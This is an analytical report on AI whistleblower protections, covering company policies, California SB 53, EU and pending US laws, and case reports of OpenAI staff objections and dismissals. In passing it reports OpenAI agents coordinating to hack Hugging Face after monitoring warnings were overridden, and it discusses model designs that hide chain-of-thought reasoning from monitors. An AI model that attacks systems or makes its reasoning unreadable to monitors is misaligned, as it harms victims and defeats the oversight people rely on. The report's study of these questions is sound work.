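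AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study to show why reporting systems are worth having. The study analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The relationship may not be causal, because well-run companies might both encourage reports and stay out of court. Fines and lawsuits also mainly measure misconduct, so they are little help in judging whether a reporting system can correct an honest but mistaken judgement about a model.

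The campaign has had mixed results. Anthropic published its policy five months after the launch, but in January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not published theirs. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

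Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed only parts of their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public policy and pointed to Google's code of conduct. In its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the institute disagreed that the policy was public, though it noted that the code describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta's code of conduct mentioned a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the institute couldn't retrieve. xAI had stated that employees could tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but it said in the institute's survey that its internal policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. An xAI researcher who thought a lawful release was reckless would apparently have no formal internal channel for raising the concern.

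Neither the institute's scores nor AIWI's company table includes Microsoft. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven companies' public disclosures, found wide variation in scope, protection from retaliation and independence of review. Since the start of 2026, California has required certain AI companies to offer anonymous channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Employees may therefore have channels whose detailed rules have not been published.

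### Scores for person, record and decision

The table rates what each company has disclosed on a scale of none, weak, moderate and strong.

| Policy | Person | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Moderate: forbids retaliation but specifies no remedies | Weak: compliance team tracks concerns but need not send them to the safety board | Weak: compliance team may escalate, but the release can go ahead |
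| Anthropic, December 2025 | Moderate, but only for reports of noncompliance | Weak: a senior officer receives the report, and the company promises monitoring | Weak: the officer can act on noncompliance, but a disagreement about risk may not qualify |
| Google DeepMind, code of conduct and survey answers | Moderate, largely on its own account | Weak: deadlines for replies, but no public rules on keeping reports | Weak: employees can escalate after a missed deadline, on its own account |
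| Meta, code of conduct | Weak: a general ban on retaliation | Weak: partial credit for documentation | None disclosed |
| xAI, survey answers and public statement | Weak: protects reports to regulators | None disclosed | None disclosed |

No company earns a "strong", and each does at least as well at protecting the employee who raises a concern as at protecting the decision. An employer can forbid retaliation without giving up control over its releases, whereas a right to delay a release would limit what executives can do.

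OpenAI could improve its score for protecting decisions without giving anyone a veto. Its compliance team asks who made a decision and what they knew, and can often find out in a few days from emails and meeting papers. The company could hold a release for up to five working days while the team investigates, and send the objector's memo to the safety board if the board hadn't seen it. For the researcher with the virus memo, five days would be enough to find out that the board had received a single line. OpenAI would need to allow only one hold per issue, because a determined objector might otherwise file a new concern before every launch.

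## Laws: what whistleblower protection covers

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their reporting policies at any time, and employees may have no way to enforce them in court. A statute gives employees rights that their employer cannot take back. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a statute specifically for AI companies that the governor approved in September 2025. It imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models and adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

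### Who can report what in California

According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and the theft of a model that leads to injury or damage. A researcher who tests whether a model could help a novice grow a virus clearly qualifies, but a product designer alarmed by her results probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. OpenAI may go further than the law requires, since AIWI found that its policy doesn't restrict which employees can use the anonymous channel for these concerns.

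A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, which is close to OpenAI's threshold for systemic risk. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

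SB 53 can protect a researcher who simply thinks a decision is reckless, because the danger can count even if nobody has broken a law. But the definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. If a manager tells the virus researcher that everything in the model's answers is in a textbook, the manager is therefore disputing both her science and her legal protection. The danger clause doesn't protect an employee who worries that a chatbot deepens its users' delusions, even if thousands of users suffer, because the harm doesn't come from a single incident of a listed kind.

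A covered employee who tested a model can take her concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, and may leave out directors who are not employees. If she wrote directly to the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a court would have to decide whether being able to halt a release gives the chair authority over her.

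### What large developers must do

SB 53 places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these dangers and violations anonymously, and must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing in OpenAI's January 2026 policy.

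The quarterly duty protects the record of an objection better than any of the company policies, because the directors must receive the disclosures themselves and not just a count. But it applies only to reports made through the anonymous process, so a memo to a manager doesn't trigger it. The briefing can also come too late. If the researcher files her report the day after a quarterly briefing and the model ships two weeks later, the directors might not see her report until 11 weeks after the release. The act doesn't require them to reply.

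The act also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An employee who reports that a team skipped a test required by the framework is therefore reporting a breach of state law. The company can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives employees who object to the change an official explanation to dispute.

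If her manager punishes her, the rules of proof favour her. Suppose he moves her to another team two months after the virus memo. She must show that the memo more likely than not contributed to the move. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. That is hard to do if the manager's only explanation is that he lost confidence in her. She can also ask a court for a temporary order, perhaps to keep her old role while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

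### Reports that stay inside the company

Employees outside SB 53's definition can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older California law that covers workers in all industries. It protects people who report violations of federal, state or local law to a government agency or within their company, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI explain in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The worried product designer could use it to report that her employer had broken its safety framework, but not to report a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

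California also makes retaliation easier to prove by presuming that an employer who dismisses or demotes someone within 90 days of a protected report did so because of the report. The employer can rebut the presumption. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), recommends that Congress copy the rule.

Federal law gives less protection to people who report only to their employer. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an executive had told senior management about suspected breaches of securities law but had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. After the company dismissed him, he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law. The Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation. The older Sarbanes-Oxley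 Act does protect internal reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies, which now include Anthropic.

These laws matter to a safety researcher if her company misleads investors about a model's risks. She then also has a financial incentive to report outside the company. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Debevoise, says the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. AIWI reports that the National Whistleblower Center generally advises against internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. An employee who follows OpenAI's advice to start with ordinary discussion could lose a federal claim if she doesn't also go to the SEC.

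### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report certain breaches of EU law. Since August 2026, it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects former workers, contractors and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers, so it covers more people than SB 53. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer punishes someone after they report a breach, it must prove that it had another reason.

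Like section 1102.5, the directive protects only reports about breaches of law, though the reporter only needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. It can still cover AI safety concerns, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The virus researcher could argue that a release with weak safeguards fails that duty, but the company would reply that it had assessed the risk and reached a different conclusion.

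The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but the laws against retaliation are national and may not protect her against an American employer.

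The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, incentives and independence that encourage unbiased risk assessment, and "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". They also include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and that lead to appropriate action.

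That phrase describes a minority safety judgement better than any whistleblower statute, because it covers challenges to decisions as well as reports of wrongdoing. But the code offers these signs only as examples, and a company could let people challenge a decision in a meeting and still release the model the same day.

### The federal bill and other American rules

No federal statute specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unanimous consent is quick, but any one senator can block a bill by objecting, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as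 it wraps up its work* (2026).

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship should help, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

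The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, their supervisors, or colleagues with authority to act. A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other damage. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

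The bill covers violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the response. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defense. They may overstate the burden of proof, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. But the wording would hurt an employee whose concern was fairly heard and rejected, because if the safety board had read her memo and answered in writing, the company could claim that it had responded appropriately.

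New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to have a safety framework. It has no whistleblower chapter like California's, so New York employees depend on section 740 of the state's labour law. Debevoise lists that section among the grounds on which dismissed employees could sue. It applies to all industries and covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. The product designer might therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

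Illinois has passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Bullock and Arnold note that the state's general whistleblower law also protects someone who believes in good faith that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An objector in Illinois could therefore claim protection without finding a breach of SB 315.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord could give employees who object to safety decisions another committee where they could raise concerns, but it is voluntary, so they could not sue a company for ignoring it.

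Congress may also replace the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that included whistleblower protections and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. They later split the draft into separate bills. Trahan's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress took over the safety rules without imposing equivalent reporting duties, companies could argue that they no longer had to give anyone a monthly update.

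### Three employees

The table shows whether each law would probably protect three hypothetical safety employees at a large AI company from retaliation. The first, an engineer, tells a regulator that executives hid a failed test. The second, a virus researcher, tells her manager and the attorney general that she objects to a release that breaks no law. The third, a colleague of hers, describes the results behind her objection to an outside evaluator without the company's permission.

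| Law | Reports a hidden danger to a regulator | Disagrees with a lawful release | Talks to an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, if she reasonably sees a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes, if the concealment broke a law | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Only if she reasonably suspects that the release breaches the AI Act | Only under the conditions for going public |
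| Federal bill, not yet law | Yes | Only if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | No |

The engineer has the best case because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she can report both a danger and a violation. She still has to choose the right office. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of safety incidents, but it isn't on the whistleblower chapter's list of recipients. If she reports there, she may have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports of law-breaking to any government agency.

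The virus researcher's protection in California depends on whether the danger is "specific and substantial". Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will contribute to a deadly outbreak. The act doesn't specify a probability, so a judge might consider that risk substantial because so many people could die, or might find it too speculative. Her claim would be stronger if she had written down which steps of growing the virus the model had helped with and why a novice would otherwise have failed.

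An employer can discipline an employee for giving an outside evaluator information that she could have taken to the attorney general with legal protection, even if the evaluator understands the results much better than a government lawyer would. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it gives employees no right to speak to those third parties.

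Evaluators also lack protection under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an evaluation organisation is usually neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI company. She might discover that the company had published only the favourable results, or had designed a test to understate what the model could do. If the company then pressed her employer to take her off the project, she would probably have no claim against the company.

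### Who can stop a release

None of these whistleblower rules lets an employee delay a model's release by objecting to it. A Californian court can order a company to keep the virus researcher in her job while her case continues, but SB 53 gives it no power to keep the model off the market. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.02% of the total, which is unlikely to change a decision about an important release.

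European officials have more power, because the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. A report to the AI Office could therefore lead to a model's withdrawal in Europe. But the employee who sends it can't force the Commission to act, and officials would need time to check her evidence, so a warning ten days before a launch would probably not stop the launch.

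In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would go further than any current federal law. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An employee who objected would still have to persuade an official to use the power, as she now has to persuade her company's executives, but the official would have no shares in the company.

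Legislators have a sound reason to protect people more readily than their judgements. Courts, like OpenAI's compliance staff, can establish how a manager treated an employee more easily than whether the employee's memo was right, and each month a court spent on the scientific question could cost the company a lot of money. Requiring someone independent to read the memo before release would avoid both problems, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does this.

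### Should the laws cover more?

Advocates of broader laws argue that protecting only reports of law-breaking is too narrow. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in 2024 asking for a right to warn about risks that were not yet illegal. Workers in some other fields are already protected when they report dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold cite rules for federal employees and for railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

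Bullock and Arnold also warn against protecting employees only when a company violates its own policy. Such a law would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, since each promise would create another possible violation. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by also protecting reports of serious danger, but it fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which still gives them a reason to promise less.

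Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some support for broader definitions of who can report. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. An AI law that omits evaluators could fail in the same way.

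They also question whether the remedies would make up for what employees lose. Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the cash as back pay, doubling the award would only match her normal total pay. It wouldn't compensate her for any rise in the value of shares she never received. Employees who need a visa could also lose the right to stay in the country, and the bill doesn't address immigration status.

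Companies have two serious objections to wider protection. Whistleblowers could expose trade secrets that may be worth billions, and a whistleblower who describes a dangerous capability may also reveal how to build it. Bullock and Arnold answer that a secure government office for these reports would reduce the risk of leaks. California has done some of this by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. These precautions make a report to a regulator much safer for the company than a conversation with a journalist.

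The other objection is that many reports will be wrong. Debevoise observes that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the wider context for a company's decisions. In the earlier example of three reviewers, a model with exactly one objection was still safe in about 16 cases out of 17, so a regulator that heard from every lone objector would spend most of its time on false alarms. Yet a law that protected only people who turned out to be right would leave those 16 objectors unprotected, and the one with a valid warning could not know beforehand that she was covered. Requiring a reasonable belief is a better compromise, because it excludes careless and dishonest reports without punishing honest mistakes.

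Wider protection could also protect employees who perform poorly. Someone who expects a bad review could file a safety concern to gain a 90-day presumption of retaliation. The employer could rebut the presumption with records from before the report, so the danger is manageable. But managers would have to document problems earlier. The prison sentences that Gitau and colleagues propose for managers who knowingly retaliate are harder to defend. Managers might respond by keeping anything that looks like a safety objection out of writing, which would damage the record that investigators need.

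Protecting employees who talk to evaluators seems worth the risk when the evaluator already has access to the model and has agreed to keep secrets. Public disclosure is a harder case because no court can recover a training method once it is on the internet. Gitau and colleagues would protect it under much the same conditions as EU law, such as an imminent danger or a failed earlier report, and also when the employee reasonably believed that official channels would be futile. A court could check a claim of imminent danger against test results, and a claim of a failed report against the report's date and the reply. Futility is a weaker condition because almost any employee whom the leadership has just overruled will think another report is pointless.

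## Case reports: objections overridden and objectors dismissed

California's protections for AI whistleblowers took effect only in 2026, so people in most of the best-known disputes did not have them. They took their objections to a director, a manager or the press. Most of these disputes were at OpenAI, and outsiders know some of them only from one person's account, which the company denies or won't discuss.

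### GPT-4 before its release

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the joint safety board's knowledge, so nobody on the board could object. Microsoft at first denied the test, then withdrew its denial in June 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's release. It did so after a former OpenAI employee reported the test and journalists asked questions, as Senator Warren's office (2024) recounts in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

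This case would not appear in statistics on overrides, because Microsoft bypassed the reviewers instead of overruling them. Warren asked OpenAI to list every time its products had bypassed safety protocols. That list would usefully supplement any count of rejected recommendations.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in the same year, found the model very capable and its safeguards easy to get around. He thought the testing effort was too small for what was at stake. After asking a few people he trusted for advice, he took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not used the model. OpenAI removed him from the programme and told him he had been indiscreet. Labenz later gave this account on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*.

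OpenAI had a plausible reason for removing Labenz, since a company needs testers to keep unreleased models secret. But he lost access whether or not he was right about the safeguards, and as an outside tester he had no claim to the protections that companies offer employees. Labenz has since said that OpenAI prepared the release more carefully than he had expected, so he may have been partly wrong, or OpenAI may already have shared his concerns. Little other evidence is available to check his account.

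### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes later reports that he had misled one director about whether a second wanted to remove a third. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

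People disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. Warren's office cites a Reuters report that the directors worried about selling advances before understanding their consequences. OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If he did, the two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee safety without reliable information from the chief executive.

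According to Transformer, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to those who wanted to leave. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they couldn't run an AI company without its researchers. They had explained so little that employees who might have sympathised had no evidence to judge. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

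Staff and investors would find it much easier to accept a halt to a single release than the loss of a popular chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, with its narrower power to halt releases, might therefore succeed where the 2023 board failed. Its position would be stronger if it could show employees the objection and the evidence behind it.

The review ended in March 2024 and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. Investigators who hear only from people willing to be identified will probably hear less criticism of the chief executive, particularly once he is back in charge.

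### Aschenbrenner and the Superalignment team

Sutskever also led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In April 2024, the company dismissed team member Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had left the team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking information.

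Aschenbrenner says the leak accusation was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to the dismissal. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. According to *OpenAI #8* (thezvi), OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028. The company also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document.

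According to thezvi, if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext for dismissing him. The account gives only his side, but an investigator could check much of it. An online document lists who has access to it, and a search of OpenAI's public statements would show whether the timeline was secret.

Concerns about OpenAI's security continued after he left the company. In 2023 he had warned that the Chinese authorities might gain access to its technology. In November 2026, Reuters reported that staff had warned executives and the board for years about weak security, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter described the warnings. Employees with access to a shared code repository could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their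 own work. OpenAI replied that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects.

One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI had moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. The company seems to have acted on concerns like Aschenbrenner's more than two years after dismissing him, though nothing links the change to his warning. Tighter security also limits dissent if it leaves fewer employees able to read about a project and notice that it is dangerous.

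Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned on the same day in May 2024. Leike's announcement, quoted by Fortune (2024), was just "I resigned." Three days later he explained that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Part of the dispute was about computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, but Leike said his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough for their experiments. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of his resignation, less than a year after announcing it. The company described this as integrating the group more deeply into its research.

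It is hard to tell after ten months whether a company has broken a four-year promise. OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still claimed it would catch up. If the company had promised a share for each quarter, Leike could have told the board exactly how much was missing.

Transformer counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about safety, including the two dismissals. Not all of them gave safety as a reason, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, did, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He and a former colleague, William Saunders, later wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune, 2024). They had lost their influence inside the company by resigning, but they could now speak to legislators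 without asking a manager.

### Silence agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI routinely asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, so they couldn't explain their silence. Kokotajlo gave up his shares to remain free to criticise the company.

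In May 2024, Vox published an article about the terms. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the terms. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, that he was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. His last point may well be true, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

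Departing employees became free to criticise OpenAI only after the press obtained the documents. It isn't clear whether anyone had objected internally to the non-disparagement terms, or what happened if they did. In July 2024, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former employees.

That month, a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. According to a summary by Senator Warren's office, they alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive the whistleblower rewards Congress had created. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was changing the terms, because they thought companies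 would otherwise keep signalling that staff should stay quiet.

In the 2024 open letter on a right to warn, signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism of risks, create an anonymous route to directors, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous reporting line. The signatories made general accusations and described few incidents, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized. The lack of detail made the accusations hard to judge, but people who say confidentiality agreements restrict them can't easily publish confidential details to prove it.

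In the summer of 2024, a former employee said that safety work on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, had been "rushed and not very solid" to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both sides could agree that the team did all the required tests in too little time, yet disagree about whether that counts as cutting corners.

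### A warning before the Hugging Face breach

A similar disagreement about speed had more serious consequences in 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Months later, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, worked together to hack the software company Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times.

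If the account is accurate, this is one of the clearest overrides among these cases, because the executives heard the objection and gave a commercial reason for proceeding. The two employees thought the company was taking too much risk. They do not seem to have reported that it broke a rule, and the executives were entitled to disagree about the risk.

On the day the Democrats sent their letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems, when run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the employees' view that better monitoring would have helped, but engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for. Somebody would also have had to read the alert and stop the agents. The replay therefore doesn't show that the monitoring the two employees could have obtained in the spring would have prevented the attack.

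According to the lawmakers, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress about the incident also did not mention the warnings.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the researchers who had recently worked on the Hugging Face investigation. It also dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the incident from outside the company.

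Korbak and Balesni's main objection concerned chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Safety staff can read it to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. During the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer but write down less. Such models might be more capable but harder to monitor.

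Balesni raised his objections through several internal routes, according to Hindustan Times. He posted Ryan Greenblatt's proposal against such designs in a company chat channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he shared with colleagues and discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

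Korbak also objected that METR would get too little access to investigate the Hugging Face incident properly. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt to help examine the logs, and Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

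On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, managers called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

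The researchers and Greenblatt all deny leaking confidential information. Each of the three describes a different reason that OpenAI gave them orally for the dismissal.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher reports it | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
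| Korbak | He communicated improperly with METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | The access itself was not a problem |

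OpenAI told NPR, in a report republished by KJZZ, that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement published on 9 October and reproduced by Financial Express, the company's research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had discussed in public. They said that OpenAI never dismisses anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

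The researchers had published a letter the day before, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, they write, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They asked the company to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable, let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

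OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations, but the company stood by its decision to dismiss the people who made them, which is an unusual combination. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant to follow the advice, because no company would announce that it opposed open dialogue. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of what it intended.

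The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. All three researchers say the agreements fall short of Altman's public promise of employee-level access for evaluators. thezvi agrees, noting that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Balesni says that in his last week he asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

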